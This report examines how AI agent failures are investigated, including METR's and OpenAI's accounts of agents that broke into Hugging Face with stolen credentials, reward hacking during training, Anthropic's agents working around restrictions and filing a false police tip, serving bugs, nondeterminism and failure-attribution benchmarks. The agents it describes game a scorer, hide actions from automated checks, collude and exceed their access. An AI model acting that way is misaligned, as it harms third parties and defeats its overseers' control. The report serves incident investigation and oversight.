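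The AI analysts made errors that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

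GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, and worried that reading about agents that colluded might make the model more likely to collude. Using a model from another developer would reduce that risk, though OpenAI might refuse to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that objection.

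The researchers checked samples by hand, but they write that they had to defer substantially to the analysts, and they did not have time to read much of what some searches produced. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate directly. They also think similar work would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI.

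Hugging Face also depended on AI analysts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company ran them over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. Elastic, a maker of search and security software, says Hugging Face used its own analysis agents after the safety filters of commercial models blocked the material, presumably because evidence of an attack resembles an attack. METR's team had trouble with similar filters until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. A victim without usable AI analysts could have a complete log but no quick way to analyze it.

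### A model that nobody could query

METR could not query the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's own researchers could not access it either. Anthropic's investigators, by contrast, could rerun Claude Mythos 5 to test their diagnosis.

Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution, because its agents had just broken into the systems of two companies. But a stored checkpoint doesn't help an investigation until somebody can run it, perhaps on computers with no outside connection. A legal duty to keep the checkpoint after an incident should also specify who may run it and under what conditions.

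After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial products. This suggests that the bare research setup contributed a great deal to the incident. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested.

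### What the investigators could answer

OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions.

| Question | Answer from METR | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The internal model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Whether other models played a small part |
| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks that allowed only the specified flaw | Whether training had led agents to treat each other's messages as instructions |
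| What happened, and in what order? | A day-by-day account, mostly of July 7 to 13 | Why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12 |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most often, that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer | Why they expected the scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks and rarely from people | Whether subtler attempts escaped the searches |
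| Did they collaborate? | Yes, with some agents assigning work to others | How much the coordination helped them |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat | How much training contributed |

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to compute the flag for any task, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks on the first day by submitting the flags. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. In its blog post, OpenAI acknowledges that most agents already had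 the right flag, which is closer to METR's account.

The difference affects the remedy. Better protection for answer keys won't stop agents that already have the answers, but removing the impossible tasks or telling agents how the scorer works might. METR's account is based on the agents' reasoning text, so its accuracy depends on how well that text reflects their real motives.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use unchanged or adapt, and outsiders can't tell which OpenAI did without seeing the prompt. Forlini also found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

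The largest gap concerns how the behavior arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. Only OpenAI has offered an answer. It used AI monitors to search the reasoning text of past training runs and found that agents had probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often during one run that contributed to the internal model. Training sometimes rewarded this. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the environment that held it, copied it into its submission and received a reward. Over the same kind of run, agents also became more likely to share data through channels OpenAI had not provided.

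This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the rewarded cheating and see whether it still attacks outside systems. OpenAI reports no such experiment, and METR had no access to the training data it would have needed to check the company's account.

### Scope and independence

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in outsiders but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The three researchers had six days over three visits. The period they agreed to examine ran from June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure until July 19. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. They also could not ask whether the incident was part of a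 wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR states that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They write that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators have less reason to worry about this, because airlines can't refuse them access after a crash.

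The researchers nevertheless valued the access highly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls it an excellent precedent. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the raw reasoning text, and nine of its researchers answered questions at a busy time. METR also thinks it is very valuable for outsiders to start while a company's own investigation is still under way. The return visits support the researchers' view of OpenAI's cooperation, because the original plan allowed only two days, and conclusions drawn then would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity.

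This access was valuable, but Jackson and Ford report that Cotra herself said the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. METR's own team could not run the internal model or analyze its training data. Legal reporting duties may not provide this access either, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's rules may not apply to that model.

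### Anthropic's searches of old runs

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic discovered its cases by searching old runs it had kept, in some cases months after the models had broken in.

The problem also occurred outside cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

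One of these actions took place in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police's system marked the tip as spam, so it did little to alert them. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable". The delay would probably have been longer, or permanent, if Anthropic had deleted these runs after 30 days, as it did by default with business customers' data in 2025.

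## Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs and the problem of repeating a failure

In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. The problem was hard to diagnose because Anthropic's engineers had limited access to the conversations, and the same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three separate bugs in the servers and software that run its models. The weights were not at fault, so an investigator who loaded the same checkpoint onto a healthy server would have found nothing wrong.

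### Three bugs at once

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's names for its smaller and larger models.

| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Poorer answers, often for a whole conversation | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration |
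| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Cause | Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | A misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips | New code triggered a hidden fault in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the TPUs |
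| Start and fix | August 5 to September 4 (30 days) | August 25 to September 2 (8 days) | August 25 or 26 to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 (9 or 10 days) and to September 12 for Opus 3 |

The postmortem gives dates for the fixes but not the diagnoses, so the periods in the last row only roughly indicate how long diagnosis took. Engineers can undo a recent change before they understand what was wrong with it, and Anthropic did not open its investigation until late August, when the routing error had been active for weeks without anyone looking for a cause.

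For about a week, two of the bugs affected Sonnet 4 at the same time, and the third may have as well. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and together they looked like random deterioration. Isolation rates in electronics assume that only one fault is present at a time, which was not true here. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how the servers share out requests) sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

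Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades the final answer may miss a corrupted token along the way. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose random variation can hide a small decline. It has since developed tests that better separate working from broken versions of its software, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, where they could catch routing errors.

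Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore lacked many of the examples they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

The company's public account changed several times. Willison (2025) quotes its status page of September 9, which described two newly resolved issues and listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the second. On September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3. The postmortem later listed three bugs and confirmed the compiler bug only for Haiku 3.5. Engineers could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, but they removed the new code there as a precaution. This was sensible, but it is still unknown whether the bug ever affected Sonnet 4.

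### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Part of the difficulty would have existed without any bug. Even at temperature zero, when a model always picks the most probable next token, its answers can vary because computers round numbers.

When a computer rounds its results, the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

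The order of additions in a model server depends on how many requests it is handling. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the chips. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example in which two processors add four numbers for each request. With a single request, they split the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. The two methods may give results that differ in the last digits. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and all later text then builds on a different token.

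*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, popularized this explanation. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got the same result every time. An identical batch gives identical answers, but users can't control who else is sending requests at that moment.

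The lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical.

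An agent's actions can change in the same way, and that can do harm that two names for a birthplace do not. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 queries from a tool-use benchmark and found two in which the model made a different tool call when only the shape of the batch changed. If the projector assistant was close to undecided between asking and buying, other customers' requests could have changed which it did. Qi and colleagues also found an exception to the lab's explanation. On one type of Nvidia chip, a default component made answers vary even when the server handled a single request, until they switched it off.

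### What inference software offers in 2026

Batch invariance slows a server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. Zhao and colleagues tested much larger models and found that batch-invariant software could cut the number of requests served by up to 74%.

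Users of open-weight models can choose to accept that drawback. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, another popular program, describes a mode that is off by default and still in beta. The developers have validated it on dozens of models. It also works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed, a number that makes the random number generator repeat the same choices. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode.

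Newer methods lose less speed by fixing the shape of the computation and keeping the fast standard software. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to one size, which raised throughput by 15 to 324% over batch-invariant software. Qi and colleagues make only selected requests repeatable and reached more than twice the throughput of vLLM's deterministic mode. Their method would suit a provider that needs repeatability mainly for calls that spend money or delete files.

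All these guarantees are narrow. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software version, number format or how a model is divided among chips. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, so a failure on one might not recur on another even with deterministic software. Customers of a hosted model also depend on the controls the provider exposes. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, sent Claude Opus 5 a request with the temperature set to zero and got an error message saying the setting was deprecated. Anthropic had never let customers set a seed.

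### Four ways to repeat a run

Han argues that reproducibility is a profile with several measures, because a system can do well on one and badly on another. Three of them matter most to an investigator, and intermittent failures call for a fourth:

- Exact replay produces the same text at every step.
- Repeating the outcome means reaching the same final action, such as ordering the projector.
- Repeating the process means going through the same important steps, possibly in different words.
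- Matching a failure rate means failing about as often as the original system did, over many runs.

A system that gives the same answer every time today may still not reach the decision it made last year. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The usual verdict stayed the same in all 32 cases for the first two releases, but agreement with the original verdicts then fell to 29. The third and fourth releases changed the verdict in different cases. A bank could therefore keep its prompts and records intact and still be unable to recreate a decision, because the provider had replaced the model. In the OpenAI case, nobody could run the main model.

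Pinning the version helps but doesn't guarantee the same result every time. A small model on Han's own computer, at temperature zero, gave its usual verdict in all 320 runs. A hosted Claude model with a fixed version and the same temperature gave a different verdict once in 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, which allowed no such control, did so once in 960 runs, when it referred an applicant for review whom it otherwise approved. Han acknowledges that one deviation in each hosted test is too few to compare the models.

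Repeated runs can also reach the same outcome by different processes. Han built chains in which up to 50 agents pass reports to one another and the last agent decides. With ten agents and default settings, the recorded text differed between repetitions in all 32 cases, but in seven of them the verdict stayed the same. Han also ran a comparison that ignored wording and checked only the numbers and recommended actions in each step. A single small model repeated these in a quarter of the cases, and chains of five or more agents in none, although adding steps by itself makes the test harder to pass.

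The verdicts were more repeatable with 40 agents than with five because the longer chain sent all eight money-laundering cases for further review, including ones that a single agent had cleared. A regulator who measured only whether outcomes repeated would have scored this as an improvement.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If every run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is 373 runs when p = 0.008. In the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, 18 runs would have been enough. On Google's cloud service, where it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, an investigator would have needed at least about 750,000.

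These are minimum figures. A misrouted request does not always produce a visibly bad answer, and if only one in ten did, the investigator would need 3,744 runs instead of 373. The runs must also be independent. Because Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on one server, 373 messages in a single conversation could all have been routed correctly. If the investigator reruns the prompts on a test server with correct routing, the failure will never appear.

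An investigator who has seen a failure once also knows little about how often it happens. Even three failures in 373 runs show only that the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.3%. Showing that a repair has halved a rate of 0.8% takes nearly 6,000 runs before the repair and as many after it, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. That many runs are practical for short prompts, but the projector assistant worked for 40 minutes. Repeating its task 373 times, one run after another, would take more than ten days, and the investigator would need a simulated shop so that the assistant did not buy more projectors.

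### What a replay has to store

For an agent, the list of things to store is longer than for a single prompt. Most items on it have already caused a measured difference in somebody's experiment:

| Item | Effect of losing or changing it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Later releases of Claude Opus changed the verdict in 3 of Han's 32 cases |
| Scaffold version and system prompt | At temperature zero, one agent and a chain of ten agents built on the same model agreed in only 16 of the 32 cases |
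| Settings and seeds | Without a fixed temperature or seed, a small model gave its usual verdict in 83% of runs instead of all of them |
| Serving software and hardware | The compiler bug gave wrong results on TPUs, while Anthropic's test code gave correct ones on ordinary processors |
| Batch shape, or a deterministic mode | The tool call changed in 2 of the 188 queries that Qi and colleagues tested |
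| Tool results, including errors | The agent reads today's web page or account balance and takes a different path |

An investigator outside the provider can usually save the scaffold, the settings and the tool results. The provider controls the checkpoint, the serving software and the batch, and a customer may never learn which kind of chip produced an answer. A rule requiring developers to keep only the checkpoint would have preserved nothing useful about Anthropic's three bugs.

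### Tamper-evident recorders

NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for AI agents, saves much of what a customer can save. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes the October release, which stores each run as a "capsule", a folder that holds the model calls, the tool calls, a description of the software environment and the rules for replaying the run. The operator can seal the capsule with a digital signature, a timestamp from an outside service, and an entry in a log designed to reveal any change to earlier entries. If somebody edits a file after sealing, verification fails.

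Three of the recorder's five replay modes inspect the stored record without running anything. One of these is called "exact", but it only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact replay. "Mocked" replay runs the agent's code again and feeds it the stored responses in place of a live model. If the code makes a request for which the capsule has no response, the replay stops with an error by default. Mocked replay would work well for finding out whether the projector assistant's scaffold lost a confirmation question, but it can't show whether the model would ask the question again, because the model does not run. The fifth mode, "intervention", lets an investigator change a stored response and is still experimental.

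Replay has so far worked less well than sealing. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September evaluation of an earlier release, verification caught all three kinds of tampering tested. Mocked replay supplied every model response from the capsule, but only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the recorder did not yet supply stored tool results. The recorder captured every expected model call and every call through the main tool protocol it supports, but its logs were only about 65% complete, measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario was supposed to produce. The October release supplies stored results for some kinds of tool, but nobody has repeated the evaluation.

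A seal shows that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but not that the record was true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false capsule and that no later check will detect it. In most companies the key holder would be the operator, which may be the party under investigation. The seal would probably also not reveal an entry that the agent had falsified during the run, and METR found such entries in some of OpenAI's transcripts. Some researchers propose that the outside services an agent calls should sign receipts for those calls, which would give investigators a second record that the operator does not control.

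If NovaFabric's recorder fails, the agent keeps working and the gap is recorded in the capsule. A logging fault therefore doesn't interrupt the company's business, but the company may lose the evidence it most needs. Aviation rules are stricter about broken recorders. NovaFabric also stores full prompts and responses at every setting, which helps investigators but creates a privacy risk. It doesn't try to record the model's internal reasoning.

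### Repeating a failure without explaining it

The compiler bug dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero and added a workaround. They found a cause only in August 2025. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so the most probable token could differ between steps. The engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a second fault that it had been hiding, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behavior also depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

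Anthropic's first explanation was correct but incomplete, even though engineers had a short program that demonstrated it. Repeating a failure lets investigators test explanations, but it doesn't show them which one to test. In a perfect replay of the projector run, the agent would order the same projector with the same reasoning text every time. To find the cause, an investigator has to change one thing per run, such as deleting hidden text from the shop's page or restoring the rule about confirmation, and see whether the purchase stops. NovaFabric's intervention mode only partly supports this. A changed model response reaches the agent's code when it runs again, but a changed tool result alters only the new capsule, so the investigator could not yet use this mode to test whether the shop's page caused the purchase.

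## Benchmarks for locating the failing step in an agent's record

Rerunning an agent with one change at a time is slow, and sometimes nobody can run the model that failed. Reading the trace would be faster, if the trace is enough to find the error. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether it is by giving a language model, the judge, the trace of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure. They call this task failure attribution. The share of runs in which the judge identifies the right step is the closest equivalent for AI agents to the isolation rates used in electronics.

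### Who&When, TRAIL and MAST

Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task and send one another messages. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose orchestrator directs agents for browsing, reading files and writing code. In the other 126, a manager agent assembled a team of expert agents for each question. People labeled every run with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

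The decisive error in a failed run is the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. The annotators had to imagine how the run would have continued after the correction, because nobody reran it. A real rerun might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the definition doesn't specify how often it must succeed. *AgenTracer*, a later project, obtained labels by changing steps and replaying the runs.

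Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a trace. The judge read all of it at once, read it step by step until it labeled a step as the error, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random guess finds the step in about 12% of the 126 runs by assembled teams.

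*TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025) is a harder benchmark. Its 148 traces often contain several errors, and the judge has to give the location and type of each. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, such as repeating a step, stopping too early and verifying a result incorrectly. The paper's annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) credits MAST with showing that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as a single model's errors.

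A MAST label describes a symptom, which can have very different causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude reread 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. Claude labeled 44 of the runs "incorrect verification" and traced 16 of those to a wrong decision, 16 to an invented fact, six to a garbled handoff between agents, four to a misread observation and two to a defective task description. An engineer who knew only the label would not know what the verifier should have checked. Wang and colleagues have not yet measured whether people agree with Claude's annotations.

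### A trace with two defensible answers

Suppose the assistant that bought the projector has four components, and its trace looks like this:

| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Reads the manager's request for a shortlist and writes down the task as "buy the best projector under $1,200" |
| 2 | Browser | Compares three projectors and chooses one at $1,180 |
| 3 | Browser | Puts it in the shop's cart |
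| 4 | Checker | Compares the cart with the planner's task and the manager's request, and approves it |
| 5 | Buyer | Pays without asking the manager |
| 6 | Planner | Sends the receipt |

The error becomes visible at step 5, when the assistant spends the money. One annotator chooses step 1, because given the right task, the browser would have compiled a list and no purchase would have followed. Step 1 is the earliest step whose correction prevents the failure, so it is the decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

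A second annotator chooses step 4. The checker's job was to catch mistakes like the planner's, and it had the manager's request, so the run was recoverable until the checker approved the cart. This choice follows the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that if a later component is responsible for correcting an error and doesn't, the missed correction is the decisive step. A third annotator could defend step 5, since the assistant normally asks before it pays.

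None of the annotators has misread the trace, and the office would probably want all three repairs. But a benchmark that accepts only one step gives a judge no credit for choosing another annotator's step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an alternative that accepts several failure-inducing steps per run and also grades the judge's explanation.

Annotators disagree. In the first round of labeling for their benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured agreement of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale similar to kappa. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 486 failed runs and kept an answer if at least two agreed. About 2% of the customer service runs, which averaged 29 steps, got no usable label, as did 8% of the coding runs, which averaged 120.

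Claude's rereading of Who&When shows how much the choice of failing step depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues asked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, whether or not the run could still have recovered. In 40 of 88 runs, this was the step that people had labeled decisive. In 37 it came earlier, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and in 11 it came later. In at least a quarter of the 95 runs, Claude also recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, so correcting only one might not have been enough.

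The labels also omit faults in the scaffold. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's annotators attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. Those agents may well have made earlier mistakes, but a label that names only an agent and a step can't record the crash. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

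### What a fuller record adds

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from these records. In the projector trace, such a record would contain the checker's approval but not the text it was checking. If the checker had received only the planner's mistaken task, it was right to approve the cart, and there would be no case for calling step 4 the failing step.

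Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems, with complete inputs and outputs and a working copy of each system. They then withheld parts of the record from the judge:

| Evidence the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Inputs and outputs, without the description | 57% | 23% |
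| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Complete trace, and reruns to test its candidates | 67% | 33% |

The complete trace raised step accuracy by 76% over outputs alone, which is direct evidence that more complete logs improve diagnosis. Reruns added only three percentage points. The judges also knew the correct answer to the task, and without it their step accuracy with the complete trace fell from 30% to 26%. Someone investigating the projector purchase would know what should have happened, but after a failed piece of research there may be nobody who knows the right answer.

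Newer models do much better. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published CatchBench results for eleven judges on the 126 Who&When runs by assembled teams. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of them, compared with 21.1% for the best method that analyzed a run's structure without a language model. In separate, repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The sample is too small to show whether GPT-5.5 is better than the next three judges. Zhao and colleagues also cut every step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed evidence.

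About half is a large improvement on 14.2%, though the two figures cover different sets of runs. The 126 runs are also short, typically around ten steps, and CatchBench leaves out the longer Magentic-One runs. The AI analysts that METR used on OpenAI's agents had to read transcripts of many millions of tokens, so these scores are weak evidence of how often such analysts are right.

Some errors may leave no evidence in the trace that the judge could use. In 72% of the failed runs that Claude reread, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the failure became visible, so an attentive reader could catch it. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. In the other 28%, an investigator would probably need outside information, such as the correct answer or the state of a website.

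### Seeded errors that give themselves away

Planting errors avoids disagreements between annotators. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, introduces an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only errors that turn success into failure. The labels fit the definition of a decisive error well, because the same run succeeded without the error. The method produced 12,326 failed runs, far more than people could practically have labeled by hand.

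Planted errors can leave marks that real errors don't. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step separately, based on its words. It can't notice contradictions between steps, such as an agent calling a book ready to be placed after an earlier step reported that the book was not there. Yet using only the agents' reasoning text, it found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system and 95% of the 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs of the first system, found 58.8% of the errors.

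The first system had a second flaw. In 310 of its 311 runs, the recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error, so anyone could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning. Xu and Gao trained small models on these labels, and the models scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because the models had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped. Judges that had not been trained on these labels lost at most nine points.

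The mix of failures can also change which judge scores best, just as the mix of inserted faults changed the isolation rate in the electronics example. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both planted and natural failures, a similar word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. A tester who relied only on planted errors would have preferred the classifier, even though it is much worse at finding natural ones.

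Results also depend on the scoring rule. Aegis, another benchmark, tests whether a method can identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost as much as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Isolation rates in electronics avoid rewarding indiscriminate blame by limiting the size of the ambiguity group.

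### Stages and separate measurements

A designer can make a trace easier to diagnose by dividing the work into stages with inspectable results. Hyperscribe, an agent from the health records company Canvas Medical, listens to a medical appointment and updates the patient's chart. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe its four stages:

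1. It turns the audio into a transcript that labels each speaker.
2. It turns the transcript into instructions, such as recording a diagnosis.
3. It fills in the details of each instruction, for example the standard code for the diagnosis.
4. It turns the result into a command that changes the chart.

Each stage produces output in a set format and has its own log entries. If the chart contains a wrong diagnosis, an engineer can look for the first stage that received correct input and produced incorrect output. The designers withhold the full chart until the fourth stage, so an error copied from old records is unlikely to have entered before then.

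One clinician complained that the agent had recorded psychiatric problems as a patient's own when she had been describing her father's. The team traced the error to the second stage, where the prompt gave only vague guidance on telling speakers apart, and rewrote that prompt. Complaints of this kind then fell to two. But the team also changed the first stage by switching to a speech recognition service that was better at identifying speakers, so the drop in complaints doesn't confirm that the second stage alone was at fault.

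Shah and colleagues report no isolation rate, and Canvas Medical's own staff led the study. Their list of investigations includes a case in which one patient's data contaminated another's record, with the note "root cause unclear". Hyperscribe also processes an appointment in short segments and can revise earlier entries after each one, so an engineer has to find the right segment as well as the right stage. Still, dividing the work into stages can narrow a search, because a single model that turned audio directly into a finished note would have left the engineer no transcript or instructions to compare.

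Dividing a system into stages helps less with diagnosis if the only measurement combines them. Suppose a system retrieves documents and then writes an answer from them, and its score is the average of retrieval quality and writing quality. Retrieval at 0.9 and writing at 0.5 would give the same score as the reverse. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), proves more generally that no single continuous score can identify the quality of every stage when there are two or more. A system with k stages needs at least k independent measurements.

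Guo tested whether scoring each stage separately helps practitioners diagnose systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. In the first study, 24 practitioners received reports on a system with two planted faults: it retrieved outdated documents, and its answers departed from what the documents said. With commonly used scores that mix the stages, 12.5% of the practitioners identified both faults, and 75% proposed fixing the writing stage first. With separate scores, 87.5% identified both. Everyone saw the mixed scores first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

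The second study avoided that problem by dividing 32 people into three groups. Nine of the 11 people with separate scores found both faults, compared with three of the 11 with mixed scores and four of the 10 with no scores. The standard exact test gives p-values of about 0.03 for separate against mixed scores and 0.08 for separate against no scores, which is weaker evidence than Guo reports. The separate scores were also designed to measure these kinds of fault, so the studies don't show whether such scores would reveal an unforeseen one.

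### The judge's share of the score

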